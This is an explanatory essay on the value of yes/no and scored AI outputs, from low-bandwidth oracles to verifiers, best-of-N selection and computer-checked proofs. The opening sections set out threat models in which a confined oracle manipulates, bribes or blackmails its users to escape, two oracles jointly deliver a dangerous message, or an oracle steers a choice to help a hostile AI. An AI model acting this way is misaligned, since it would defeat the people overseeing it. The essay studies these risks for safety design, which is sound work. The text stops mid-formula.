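# How much useful work AI does through yes/no answers and scores

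## What yes/no and scored outputs are, and how their value can be measured

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally produces text of any length, but it can also produce just a verdict or a score. A *verdict* is an output that takes one of a few fixed values, usually yes or no, or pass or fail. A *score* is a single number that a system gives to an answer or a piece of content, such as a probability or a rating from 0 to 5.

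Yes/no answers and scores matter to AI safety because some researchers have proposed restricting a very powerful AI to outputs this short. A system that can only pick from a short list has fewer ways to do harm, but also fewer ways to help, so the proposal is worth adopting only if such answers are useful. There is now evidence on this because AI developers already rely on verdicts and scores, for reasons mostly unrelated to confinement.

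### The low-bandwidth oracle

In AI safety writing, an *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the danger that a capable enough oracle might use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its users into giving it more control. The paper assumes the worst case: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. An oracle free to choose its output would therefore pick one that leads to its release.

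Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose its answer from a list drawn up by its users, who leave out anything that might lead to its escape. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no, and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to let it out. Users who want more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that.

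The second half of the design is the reward. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will do best over the next week. After the week, the users look up the rank r of the company the oracle chose and pay out

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best performer earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the episode is over. The oracle must care about nothing that happens afterwards. If it did, it could give a series of answers that look harmless one at a time and together lead to its release.

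The list is more reliable than the reward, because ordinary software can enforce the list whatever the oracle is trying to do, while the reward's effect depends on what the oracle turns out to care about. Under *Contest* (2019), an online post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, one commenter objected to arguments of the form "manipulation earns no reward, so the model won't manipulate". On this view, whether the model manipulates depends on which model the training process would actually find, and a model that scores well in training may care about more than the current episode.

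An answer can also change the thing it is about. If an oracle predicts that a share will rise and investors rush to buy it, the prediction comes true because the oracle made it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Another commenter on the contest described a worse case, in which an oracle chooses among several courses of action and one of them would stop a hostile AI that is about to arise. If that AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different course. A short list limits what an oracle can say, but a single choice from it can still do damage if the options are weighty enough.

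### One answer and many answers

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers, so 5 bits can pick out one of 32 and 10 bits can pick out one of 1,024.

Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine users who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The users could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle would then choose from 32 safe messages, but the users would read the two together, and nobody has vetted the 1,024 possible combinations. No harm follows if the users can check the first half and settle its reward before they ask for the second. If they can only judge the whole message, each oracle can deliver its share of a dangerous one, and both gain when it works.

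"Low bandwidth" can describe the size of one answer or the total over many, and limiting the size of each answer does not limit the total. Ten thousand yes/no answers carry up to 10,000 bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary model output at about 17 bits per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so those answers could in principle encode about 600 tokens, or about a page of text. A filter that gives a million yes/no verdicts a day could send up to 125 kilobytes daily.

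Most systems now in use give very short answers in enormous numbers. If they turn out to be useful, that is good evidence that short answers are useful in bulk, but much weaker evidence that an oracle would be useful if it answered only a handful of questions and then shut down.

### Present uses, and who supplies the candidates

Verdicts and scores currently do five kinds of work. In *answering*, one system replies yes or no to another's questions, as when Rinberg and colleagues let a weaker model put ten questions to a stronger one. In *selecting*, a model writes several responses to a query and a scoring model picks one to return, a method that *FUSE* (2026) describes as a key ingredient in much recent progress. In *rewarding*, a model in training attempts problems, often in mathematics or code, and gets a reward when its answer passes a check, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).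 In *judging*, a large model scores or compares other models' outputs, which *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents as a scalable alternative to human evaluation. In *screening*, a classifier sorts content into allowed and blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of the traffic in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

In nearly all of these cases, the verdict is about something that a separate source, the *generator*, has already produced. For example, a model wrote the eight draft answers, or a user typed the message. The verdict adds a judgement to material that exists anyway and takes few resources to produce.

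An oracle's users have no such supply unless they arrange one, so they have to write L. One entry to Armstrong's contest proposed asking the oracle where investigators would find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. Its list paired every coordinate on Earth with each place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. A similar entry paired every location in a program with each of a set of bug types. A third had people write down possible lines of criticism of a plan for building safe AI, and asked the oracle which one to pursue. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) names the crime question and the plan question as joint winners.

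Choosing one of N options takes log2 N bits. Covering the Earth's surface takes about five trillion ten-metre squares, so the crime question needs roughly 42 bits to identify a square, and more to specify the basement. Armstrong's own example, choosing which of a million safety projects to fund, needs 20. Both are far above the 5 bits of the worked example. The plan question could fit into 5 bits with a list of 32 criticisms, but then the oracle can point to a fatal flaw only if a person has already thought of it. In general, a short list leaves much of the thinking to whoever writes it, while choosing from a long list that a computer can write mechanically takes more bits.

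A weaker and more trusted AI could write the list instead. Rinberg and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their work, in which the small model generates N candidate responses and the large one picks the best, using log2 N bits. An oracle run this way would do the same job as the selecting systems above, so the evidence about them would apply to it directly.

### Useful work

The useful work done by a yes/no answer or score is the improvement over the same process without it. For example, if a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly on its own, and 70% when a judge picks among several of its attempts, the judge has contributed 10 percentage points and the model the other 60.

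Decision theorists have long defined the value of information as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. *Information Systems in Management Science* gives this definition for business outcomes, and adds that applying it to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible. The difficulty is that only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The comparison is easier in experiments on AI models, because researchers can run the process twice, once with the information and once without it.

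Armstrong and O'Rourke build the comparison into the reward. Their oracle picks a research project from a list. The users fund that project and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. Without the random project, a good result might only mean that the list was full of good projects. But beating a random draw is a low bar, and funders who would otherwise ask a panel of experts should want to know whether the oracle beats the panel.

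The comparison process must match in everything except the verdict. This is easy to get wrong, because a model that asks questions and revises its work also uses more computation on the problem and might have improved without help. Rinberg and colleagues control for this by running a version in which the weaker model answers its own questions.

### How much information a verdict carries

A yes/no answer carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of a yes is p, the average information is the *binary entropy*,

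H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, this gives H = 1 bit. At p = 0.8, it gives 0.72 bits. At p = 0.01, it gives only 0.08 bits, because the answer is "no" 99 times in 100 and people could usually have guessed it.

For safety purposes, a cautious user should count the full log2 |L| bits for every answer rather than rely on the entropy. The entropy is calculated from the expected frequency of each answer, and an oracle trying to send a message has no reason to keep to those frequencies.

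Users want to know how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about the truth, a quantity called *mutual information*. Entropy doesn't measure this, because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A coin toss has an entropy of one bit but is useless as a diagnosis. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) collects worked examples from medicine. In one study of 1,057 patients, 18% had a deep vein clot, so the uncertainty about a given patient was H(0.18) = 0.68 bits. A positive-or-negative blood test removed 0.125 bits of that on average, and a clinical index with three risk levels removed 0.111. Using both removed 0.197 bits, less than the sum of 0.236, because the information they provided partly overlapped. Adding up the values of separate verdicts can therefore overstate their combined value.

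Benish also shows that turning a score into a yes/no answer can lose information. In a hypothetical test with results on a continuous scale, the exact result gives 0.106 bits of information about the disease, while the best possible cut into positive and negative gives 0.071, about a third less. The loss is similar in size in real data from exercise electrocardiograms when doctors collapse six categories of result into two.

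These figures don't measure what a bit is worth. Benish points out that news that a patient with even odds of survival has died carries the same amount of information as news that a coin landed heads. Because one bit can matter more than a thousand others, useful work has to be measured in outcomes.

### Error rates and base rates

Four quantities describe how well a verdict sorts things. Take a classifier that marks harmful messages. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful messages that it marks. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it marks by mistake. The *base rate* is the share of all messages that are harmful to begin with. *Precision* is the share of marked messages that really are harmful, and it depends on the other three. By Bayes' theorem, in the form that *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* sets out for medical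 screening,

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates and b is the base rate.

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, it marks 90 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. If half of the messages were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 95%, and the mutual information would rise from 0.03 to 0.62 bits per message. Accuracy on a balanced test set can therefore be a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on real traffic, where its target is usually rare.

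Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to a marked message. If the system blocks it automatically, users lose more than five harmless messages for every harmful one blocked, and they will notice. If a person reads the marked messages instead, the same verdicts let that person find 90 of the 100 harmful ones by reading 585 messages rather than all 10,000, which is about 94% less reading.

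## What ten yes/no answers from a stronger model add

The closest thing to a working low-bandwidth oracle is an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues in which a large model gave a smaller one only ten yes/no answers. They wanted to make a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) harder to steal. A company can do this by capping the amount of data that leaves its data centre, and the cap can be tighter if the model's normal output is shorter. The experiment is evidence about how useful ten bits are, but it provides little evidence about how safe they are, because the large model had no reason to deceive anyone.

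### The protocol

The small model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the large one Claude Opus 4.5, both released by Anthropic in late 2025 and now well behind the best models. The exchange has four steps:

1. Haiku attempts a problem and writes out a solution.
2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about that solution, such as whether its approach to the third step is correct.
3. Opus answers each question with yes or no.
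4. Haiku reads the ten answers and revises its solution.

The algorithm printed in the paper is *adaptive*, meaning Haiku sees the answer to each question before writing the next, as in the game Twenty Questions. The main results come from a simpler version in which Haiku writes all ten questions at once, so it can't use earlier answers to choose later questions. In both versions, only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the data centre. The questions don't need to be sent, because a copy of Haiku running alongside Opus can generate the same ones.

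Of the eight benchmarks, the five easier ones are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the algebra, geometry and number theory parts of MATH (competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options). The three harder ones are MBPP (short Python programs), AIME (a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

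Rinberg and colleagues report a *recovery rate*, the share of problems Haiku first got wrong that it got right after the exchange. They count only problems that Opus could solve, since otherwise it would have no knowledge to pass on. The recovery rate was 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

### What happens without the larger model

Opus's answers account for only part of the recovery in the headline figures. Some of it comes from the extra computation, and some from the choice of problems. Haiku had failed each problem on a single attempt, sometimes through bad luck, and would have got some of them right on a second try. Luck is a large factor on the harder sets. When Haiku retried 39 AIME problems that it had previously got right, it failed 59% of them.

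Both also help Haiku in the control, where it answers its own questions, so the difference between the two versions is the best estimate of what Opus's ten yes/no answers added.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers (control) | Opus answers | Difference in points | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 | 27.6% |
| MATH algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 | 31.0% |
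| MATH geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 | 37.3% |
| MATH number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.0 | 31.1% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 | 51.5% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 | 9.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 | 13.1% |

Across all 557 problems, the recovery rate was about 19% in the control and 21% with Opus's answers. That is a difference of about 11 problems, so roughly nine-tenths of the headline recovery would have happened without Opus. The 72% at the top of the headline range comes from number theory, which had only 12 problems and a 67% recovery rate in the control.

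Most of the individual differences are too small to support firm conclusions. One problem accounts for 6.7 points on GPQA, the loss on AIME is little more than one problem, and the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about three problems out of 206. The paper reports the spread over three runs, all on the same problems, so the spread doesn't show how the results would change with different problems.

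Even the clearer gains are small relative to the whole benchmark. Haiku already solved 90.3% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. Recovering an extra 4.2% of the 110 problems tested adds fewer than five correct answers, which would raise the benchmark score by about a third of a percentage point.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on seven of the benchmarks, replacing Haiku with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Opus's answers beat the control on all seven, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, which gives some reason to think the effect is real.

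### Whether Opus had the correct answers

The paper is inconsistent about whether Opus had access to the benchmark's correct answer while it replied to Haiku's questions. According to the main text, it did. But according to an appendix, Opus relied on its own solution in the main results and was given the correct one only in a separate test.

If Opus did have the answer key, its replies were probably better than an oracle's would be on a question nobody has solved. The paper's standard procedure gives the key to whichever model answers, so Haiku seems to have had it too when answering its own questions in the control. In that case its replies also contained information about the correct answer, and the difference between the two models' results measures only how much better Opus was at turning a known answer into helpful replies.

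In a further run, the answering model definitely had to work from its own solution, and the problem set was broader, including problems Opus couldn't solve. Average recovery across the eight benchmarks was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% in the control. This run also added a judge, which could end the exchange after five questions if it rated Haiku's answer highly enough. It often ended the exchange too early. With a different judge, which compared Haiku's answer with the answering model's own solution, recovery was 22.6% with Opus and 20.8% in the control. These runs are closer to real use than the main one, and in them Opus's answers added roughly zero to two percentage points.

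### Ten bits could have done far more

Ten correct yes/no answers are enough to find one item in a list of 1,024. The questioner asks whether the item is in the first half of the list, which leaves 512 candidates, and keeps halving the remaining candidates until the tenth answer leaves one. The questions can also all be written in advance. The questioner gives each item a different ten-digit binary number and asks whether each digit is a 1.

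There are only 1,000 possible AIME answers, so they fit on such a list. If the stronger model knew the answer, someone who knew no mathematics could find it within ten questions by halving the range each time. They could ask whether it is above 499 and then, depending on the reply, whether it is above 249 or 749. Opus had solved all 34 AIME problems in the test, so this method could have recovered nearly all of them. Haiku's questions recovered 6.9%, and the shortfall came from its choice of questions rather than the limit of ten.

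A model that can't work out the first five decimal places of the square root of 17 can get them from 17 yes/no questions, because the root lies between 4 and 5 and each answer can halve that interval. Rinberg and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that no sequence of such questions could give the model these digits. They use the example to suggest that yes/no questions can't solve some problems at all.

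Halving the possible answers with each question works whenever the questioner can put them in order without understanding the problem. It fails for most of the work people would want a stronger model's help with. A programmer with a broken function can't list every possible function and ask whether the correct one is in the first half. The programmer has to guess what might be wrong and ask about that, which takes some understanding of the problem.

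In the transcripts, Haiku mostly asked Opus to confirm Haiku's own steps. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus answered yes to every question, so Haiku fixed its mistake without Opus objecting to anything. In another 37%, most answers were yes, and one or two identified a real misunderstanding. In one word problem, for example, Haiku had taken "10 times more than" to mean adding ten times the amount.

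When the exchange failed, the error was often somewhere Haiku hadn't asked about. On one algebra problem, Opus confirmed each step of a factorisation whose starting point was wrong. On MBPP, Haiku asked whether to add type hints or check for negative radii, but didn't ask about the actual bug. Haiku may not have been able to predict those answers, so each could have carried close to a full bit of information, but that information wasn't about the error.

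### Better questions and more questions

To see how much the questions mattered, Rinberg and colleagues had Opus both write and answer them. Recovery rose from 37.9% to 51.5% on MBPP and from 7.9% to 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. Across all 557 problems, it rose from about 21% to 25%, twice the improvement from having Opus answer Haiku's questions.

This version breaks the ten-bit limit, though. Haiku has to read the questions, so it receives ten sentences written by Opus along with the ten answers. Haiku can learn where to look just from reading a question about whether a function should compare numbers within each pair or across all pairs. The experiment shows that good questions are valuable, but an oracle that wrote its own questions would no longer be low-bandwidth. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post accompanying the paper, calls the setting unrealistic and treats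 it as a guide to what better questioners might achieve.

Increasing the number of questions from ten to 100 helped much less. Recovery with Opus's answers rose from 23.3% to 27.6% on GSM8K but fell from 7.9% to 7.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. On MATH geometry, which had the largest gain in the ten-question test, recovery with Opus's answers fell to 36.6% while the control rose to 37.9%. When Opus wrote the questions, asking 100 instead of ten lowered recovery on MBPP from 51.5% to 43.9%.

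Other researchers have found the same weakness in simpler settings. *GuessingGame* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models often ask vague or redundant questions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) tested ways of choosing questions in an animal-guessing game. The guessing model found the animal sooner when it reasoned about the possible animals and picked the question that would best divide them than when it simply wrote a question that seemed good.

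### The cost of wrong answers

Wrong answers destroy information quickly. Suppose an answer is right 80% of the time and errors are equally likely whether the truth is yes or no. With the binary entropy H from the previous section, the most that one answer can carry is

1 − H(0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

Ten yes/no answers that are each correct 80% of the time carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to choose among about seven options, compared with 1,024 if every answer were certain to be correct. Picking one item out of 1,024 would take at least 36 answers of this reliability. Someone who trusted every answer and halved the list ten times would reach the right item only if all ten were correct, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or 11%.

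Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the reliability per question to about 90% and the chance of finding the right item to 33%, but requires 30 answers. These figures assume that errors are independent, and a model that has misunderstood the problem is likely to give the same wrong answer all three times.

The paper reproduces five exchanges that ended with Haiku giving the correct answer, and Opus got a key question wrong in two of them. One was about a shopping problem with $5 of food, $10 of other goods and $1 of tax. Haiku asked whether the total of $16 was correct, and Opus wrongly said no. In the other, Haiku had to count the cubic polynomials x³ + ax² + bx + c, with whole-number coefficients from −20 to 20, that take the same value at 2 and at exactly one other whole number. The constant c cancels out of that condition, so it can take any of its 41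 values, and the correct answer is 18 × 41 = 738. Opus told Haiku that c was not free to vary. Rinberg and colleagues credit the "no" answers in both exchanges with correcting Haiku. Since those answers were false, Haiku either ignored them or found the solution because they made it recheck its work.

### Ten questions with a list to choose from

In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), the questioner does have a list of possible targets. One copy of a model sees up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, and a second copy sees only the target paragraph. With 1,024 paragraphs, the first copy has exactly ten yes/no questions to find the target. The game tests how close models come to the theoretical limit. It doesn't test whether a strong model can help a weak one, because the same model plays both parts.

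Five of the six models tested did fairly well, together winning 22 of 40 games (55%) with 1,024 paragraphs. A blind guess would win one game in 1,024. A process that is right 94% of the time at each step would succeed about 54% of the time over ten steps. Potash estimates that reliability per round is about 93%, based on how the win rate falls as the list grows.

The questioner cannot recover from even one wrong answer, because it removes the target from the candidates and the questioner sees no sign of the error. Wrong answers accounted for 47% to 55% of the losses, depending on which model judged the games. Most of the other losses came from questions that failed to separate the target from the other paragraphs.

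Questions that split the list unevenly also hurt performance. The sixth model, Claude Opus 5, won one of its eight games at the largest list size. Across all list sizes, its opening questions got a yes 22% of the time, so they carried at most 0.76 bits each. Ten questions at that rate would leave about five candidates. Part of the shortfall came from the answering copy, which sometimes said no when the paragraph plainly supported a yes. The two models with the most even opening questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, often asked about the first letter of the article's title on the longer lists, which can split a list almost exactly in half without any knowledge of the articles.

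### Questions about an unknown idea

In *Re-Search*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the list. They gave a model the research problem from a recent machine learning paper and had it work out the paper's main idea by asking up to 100 questions. A second model, which had read the paper, answered yes, no or unknown. After every ten questions, the first model wrote its best guess, and three language models rated from 1 to 10 how much of the real idea the guess captured. The test covered 200 papers and six questioning models.

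The first ten questions brought the largest gains, between 1.3 and 3.2 points. The next 20 added 0.2 to 0.8 points, and after that three of the models almost stopped improving. The gains are measured from each model's first guess, so they include any improvement that would have come just from thinking for longer. Wrong answers can't explain much of the stall, because the answering model confused yes with no in only 1.1% of the answers that people checked.

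The weaker models got stuck because of the questions they chose. One learned that a method used some statistic of a model's weights, then asked dozens of questions to find out which one, without checking whether the main idea was something else. Another kept switching to new methods regardless of the answers.

Gao and colleagues then separated writing questions from choosing them. In each round, four models each proposed a question and one model picked which to ask. After 30 rounds, the three weaker models scored between 5.2 and 5.3, about a point higher than working alone. Which model chose made almost no difference, but choosing at random from the same questions scored only 4.4. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote all four candidate questions itself, it scored 4.6. So the weaker models could recognise a good question but seldom wrote one.

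Supplying possible ideas also helped. Gao and colleagues gave the models a survey of 20 to 42 techniques that might be relevant, which included the paper's main idea without identifying it. Final scores were up to 1.25 points higher than with a survey that had a plausible decoy in place of the main idea, and the models that did worst without the main idea gained the most. Models that asked about the real idea typically did so within three to six questions. Someone who can ask an oracle only a few questions would therefore do well to collect candidate questions and ideas from several sources first, and even a fairly weak model could help choose among them.

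## Choosing among candidate answers

Verdicts can also help choose among existing answers. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N answers to the same question, a second system (which could be a low-bandwidth oracle) scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

### How much a choice can change

Picking one of N answers takes log2 N bits, or 6.6 bits when N is 100. Another way to measure the choice is to ask how far it moves the output away from what the generator would have produced alone. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let u be the share of the generator's answers that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws it tends to be close to 1, with probability density N·u^(N−1). The *KL divergence* between the two distributions is the average, over the selected answers, of the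 logarithm of that density:

average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Natural logarithms give the result in *nats*, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For N = 100, the selection moves the distribution by 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. The figure is lower if some answers repeat or tie.

For safety, the limit on any single answer matters more than the average. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bases a bound on the fact that an answer the generator writes with probability q is selected from N drafts with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is never more than N times q. If a generator would write a certain dangerous message once in a billion drafts, an oracle choosing among 100 drafts can't raise the chance above one in ten million, however clever it is. But this limit depends on the generator, and a generator that cooperated with the oracle could deliberately include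 the message among the drafts.

### A check that is always right

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.02 and N = 100, the chance of getting a correct answer is 87%. Without the verifier, the user would have to pick an attempt at random and be right 2% of the time, so the verdicts add 85 percentage points. This gain requires 100 attempts instead of one, and a problem with p = 0.0002 would take 10,000 attempts for about the same result.

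*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model generated 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many problems, the correct answer appeared, but rarely. Choosing the most common answer fails when a wrong answer appears more often than the right one, whereas a perfect verifier can identify the right answer even if it appears only once.

The verifier depends just as heavily on the model. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, shows that someone with no idea which of 2^k answers is right may need 2^k − 1 checks to be certain of finding it. Each rejection removes only one candidate, so a competition problem with 1,000 possible answers can take up to 999 checks, while the halving method from the previous section needs ten questions. But an acceptance is worth more than the one bit it can carry, because it gives the user a usable answer.

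Checks can also replace some of an oracle's bits. In the simplest version of Yueksel's model, with one right answer and all candidates equally likely, each well-chosen bit of outside information halves the number of checks needed. Armstrong and O'Rourke's users trusted 5-bit messages but had a question with 1,024 possible answers. They wouldn't need a second oracle if they could reliably check answers themselves. The 5 bits would narrow the list to 32 candidates, and they could find the right one in at most 31 checks.

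### A check that is sometimes wrong

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, so the user needs to know the precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The formula in the first section is easier to use here in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

With p = 0.02, the odds that an answer is correct start at 2 to 98. Passing a verifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 multiplies those odds by 18, to 36 to 98, so only 27% of accepted answers are correct. Drawing more answers doesn't raise that percentage. A user who draws until one passes will need about 15 attempts on average and still be wrong 73% of the time, and a user who collects a thousand passing answers and picks one at random will do no better. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.001, the multiplier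 rises to 900 and 95% of accepted answers are correct, but getting one takes about 53 attempts on average.

The table gives the precision for problems of different difficulty, with the true-positive rate kept at 0.9.

| Share of attempts that are correct | False-positive rate 0.05 | False-positive rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 27% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 47% |

The same verifier is therefore trustworthy on easy problems and close to worthless on hard ones, where people most want help.

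In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected AI-written programs that passed the ordinary unit tests of two benchmarks and ran them against much more thorough hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. This limits the accuracy a model can reach by resampling. If 80% of a weak model's passing solutions are correct and a strong model gets 85% right on its first attempt, the weak model can't match it, however many times it resamples. Several models in the study were in this position relative to GPT-4o. All of the models are now long out of date, but the limit is arithmetic and applies to any generator with a fallible check.

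Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts to allow. They gave one point for a correct solution and tried penalties from zero to eight points for a wrong one that passed. Even with no penalty for making more attempts, the best limit was often five or fewer. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong solution was larger than the reward for a correct one.

For example, suppose half of the problems are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.02), the verifier has the 0.05 false-positive rate, and a wrong answer loses one point. The best limit is five attempts, which earns an average of 0.36 points per problem. By then, 96% of the easy problems have produced a passing answer, so further attempts go almost entirely to hard problems, where most passing answers are wrong. With no limit, the average falls to 0.22.

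Wrong solutions that passed the tests were also worse in ways the tests didn't measure. For example, they followed naming rules less often and had poorer comments.

When a check can err, it can also matter whether the user checks first or asks first. Yueksel gives an example with two equally likely answers, in which the user gets one check that errs 1% of the time and can ask an outside source one of two questions. Each question can expose one of the two possible mistakes, and misses it 1% of the time. A user who checks first can pick the question that would expose a mistake in the check, and is wrong only when both fail, once in 10,000 cases. A user who asks first is wrong at least once in 200. With a perfect check and a fixed limit on questions, the user would do no worse by asking everything first.

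Expert referees are slower than unit tests and probably much harder to fool. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the attempts and passed at least one solution for seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. That result depends on the referees as well as the systems, because someone with only the systems' papers would have to work out which ones to believe.

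### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is the strongest case for selection, because a computer can check proofs and almost never accept a wrong one. The mathematician or AI writes the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the one common kind of verifier that never passes a wrong answer. If a checker fails to accept some correct proofs, the only consequence is that more attempts are needed.

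By the autumn of 2026 the generators had become strong too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They were writing just after 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

About 45% of the papers in the release came with Lean code for a formal check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without Lean code over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University,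 told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

How the checker works is a better reason to trust the checked papers than the withdrawals are. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. More than half of all the papers had no code, so a mistake placed at random would have had a better than even chance of landing in a paper without it.

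Even so, a proof checked in Lean may not prove the paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, begins by discussing whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had released the code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it covered more, but readers could easily assume it did.

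A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

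Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the part that defines the sporadic groups. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through.

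Running the checker can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through.

AI systems now help match formal statements to theorems. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system in which some agents write and check the formal statements and definitions, while others build the proofs and request a review of the meaning when they need one. Lean then checks the finished proof. Because a model reviews the meaning, Lean may accept a proof of the wrong statement if the model's judgement is mistaken.

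### What the generator supplied

A proof checker's final verdict is one bit, and the checker can't prove anything by itself. In the 2026 results, nearly all of the mathematical content came from models that could write without a length limit. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took 88 hours. It used 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures that Hong (2026) reported in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* for a Korean news site.

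That comparison slightly understates how useful the checker is. When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports where the proof failed and what remains to be shown, and an agent can use those messages to repair the proof. In a long project, this feedback may be more useful than the final acceptance.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture separates the two contributions more clearly, because anyone can check it. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so no two inputs share an output.

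In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens took the post's wording for its headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). Alpöge had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5. Writing w for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

w³z + y²w(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

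2x − 3x²y − x³z.

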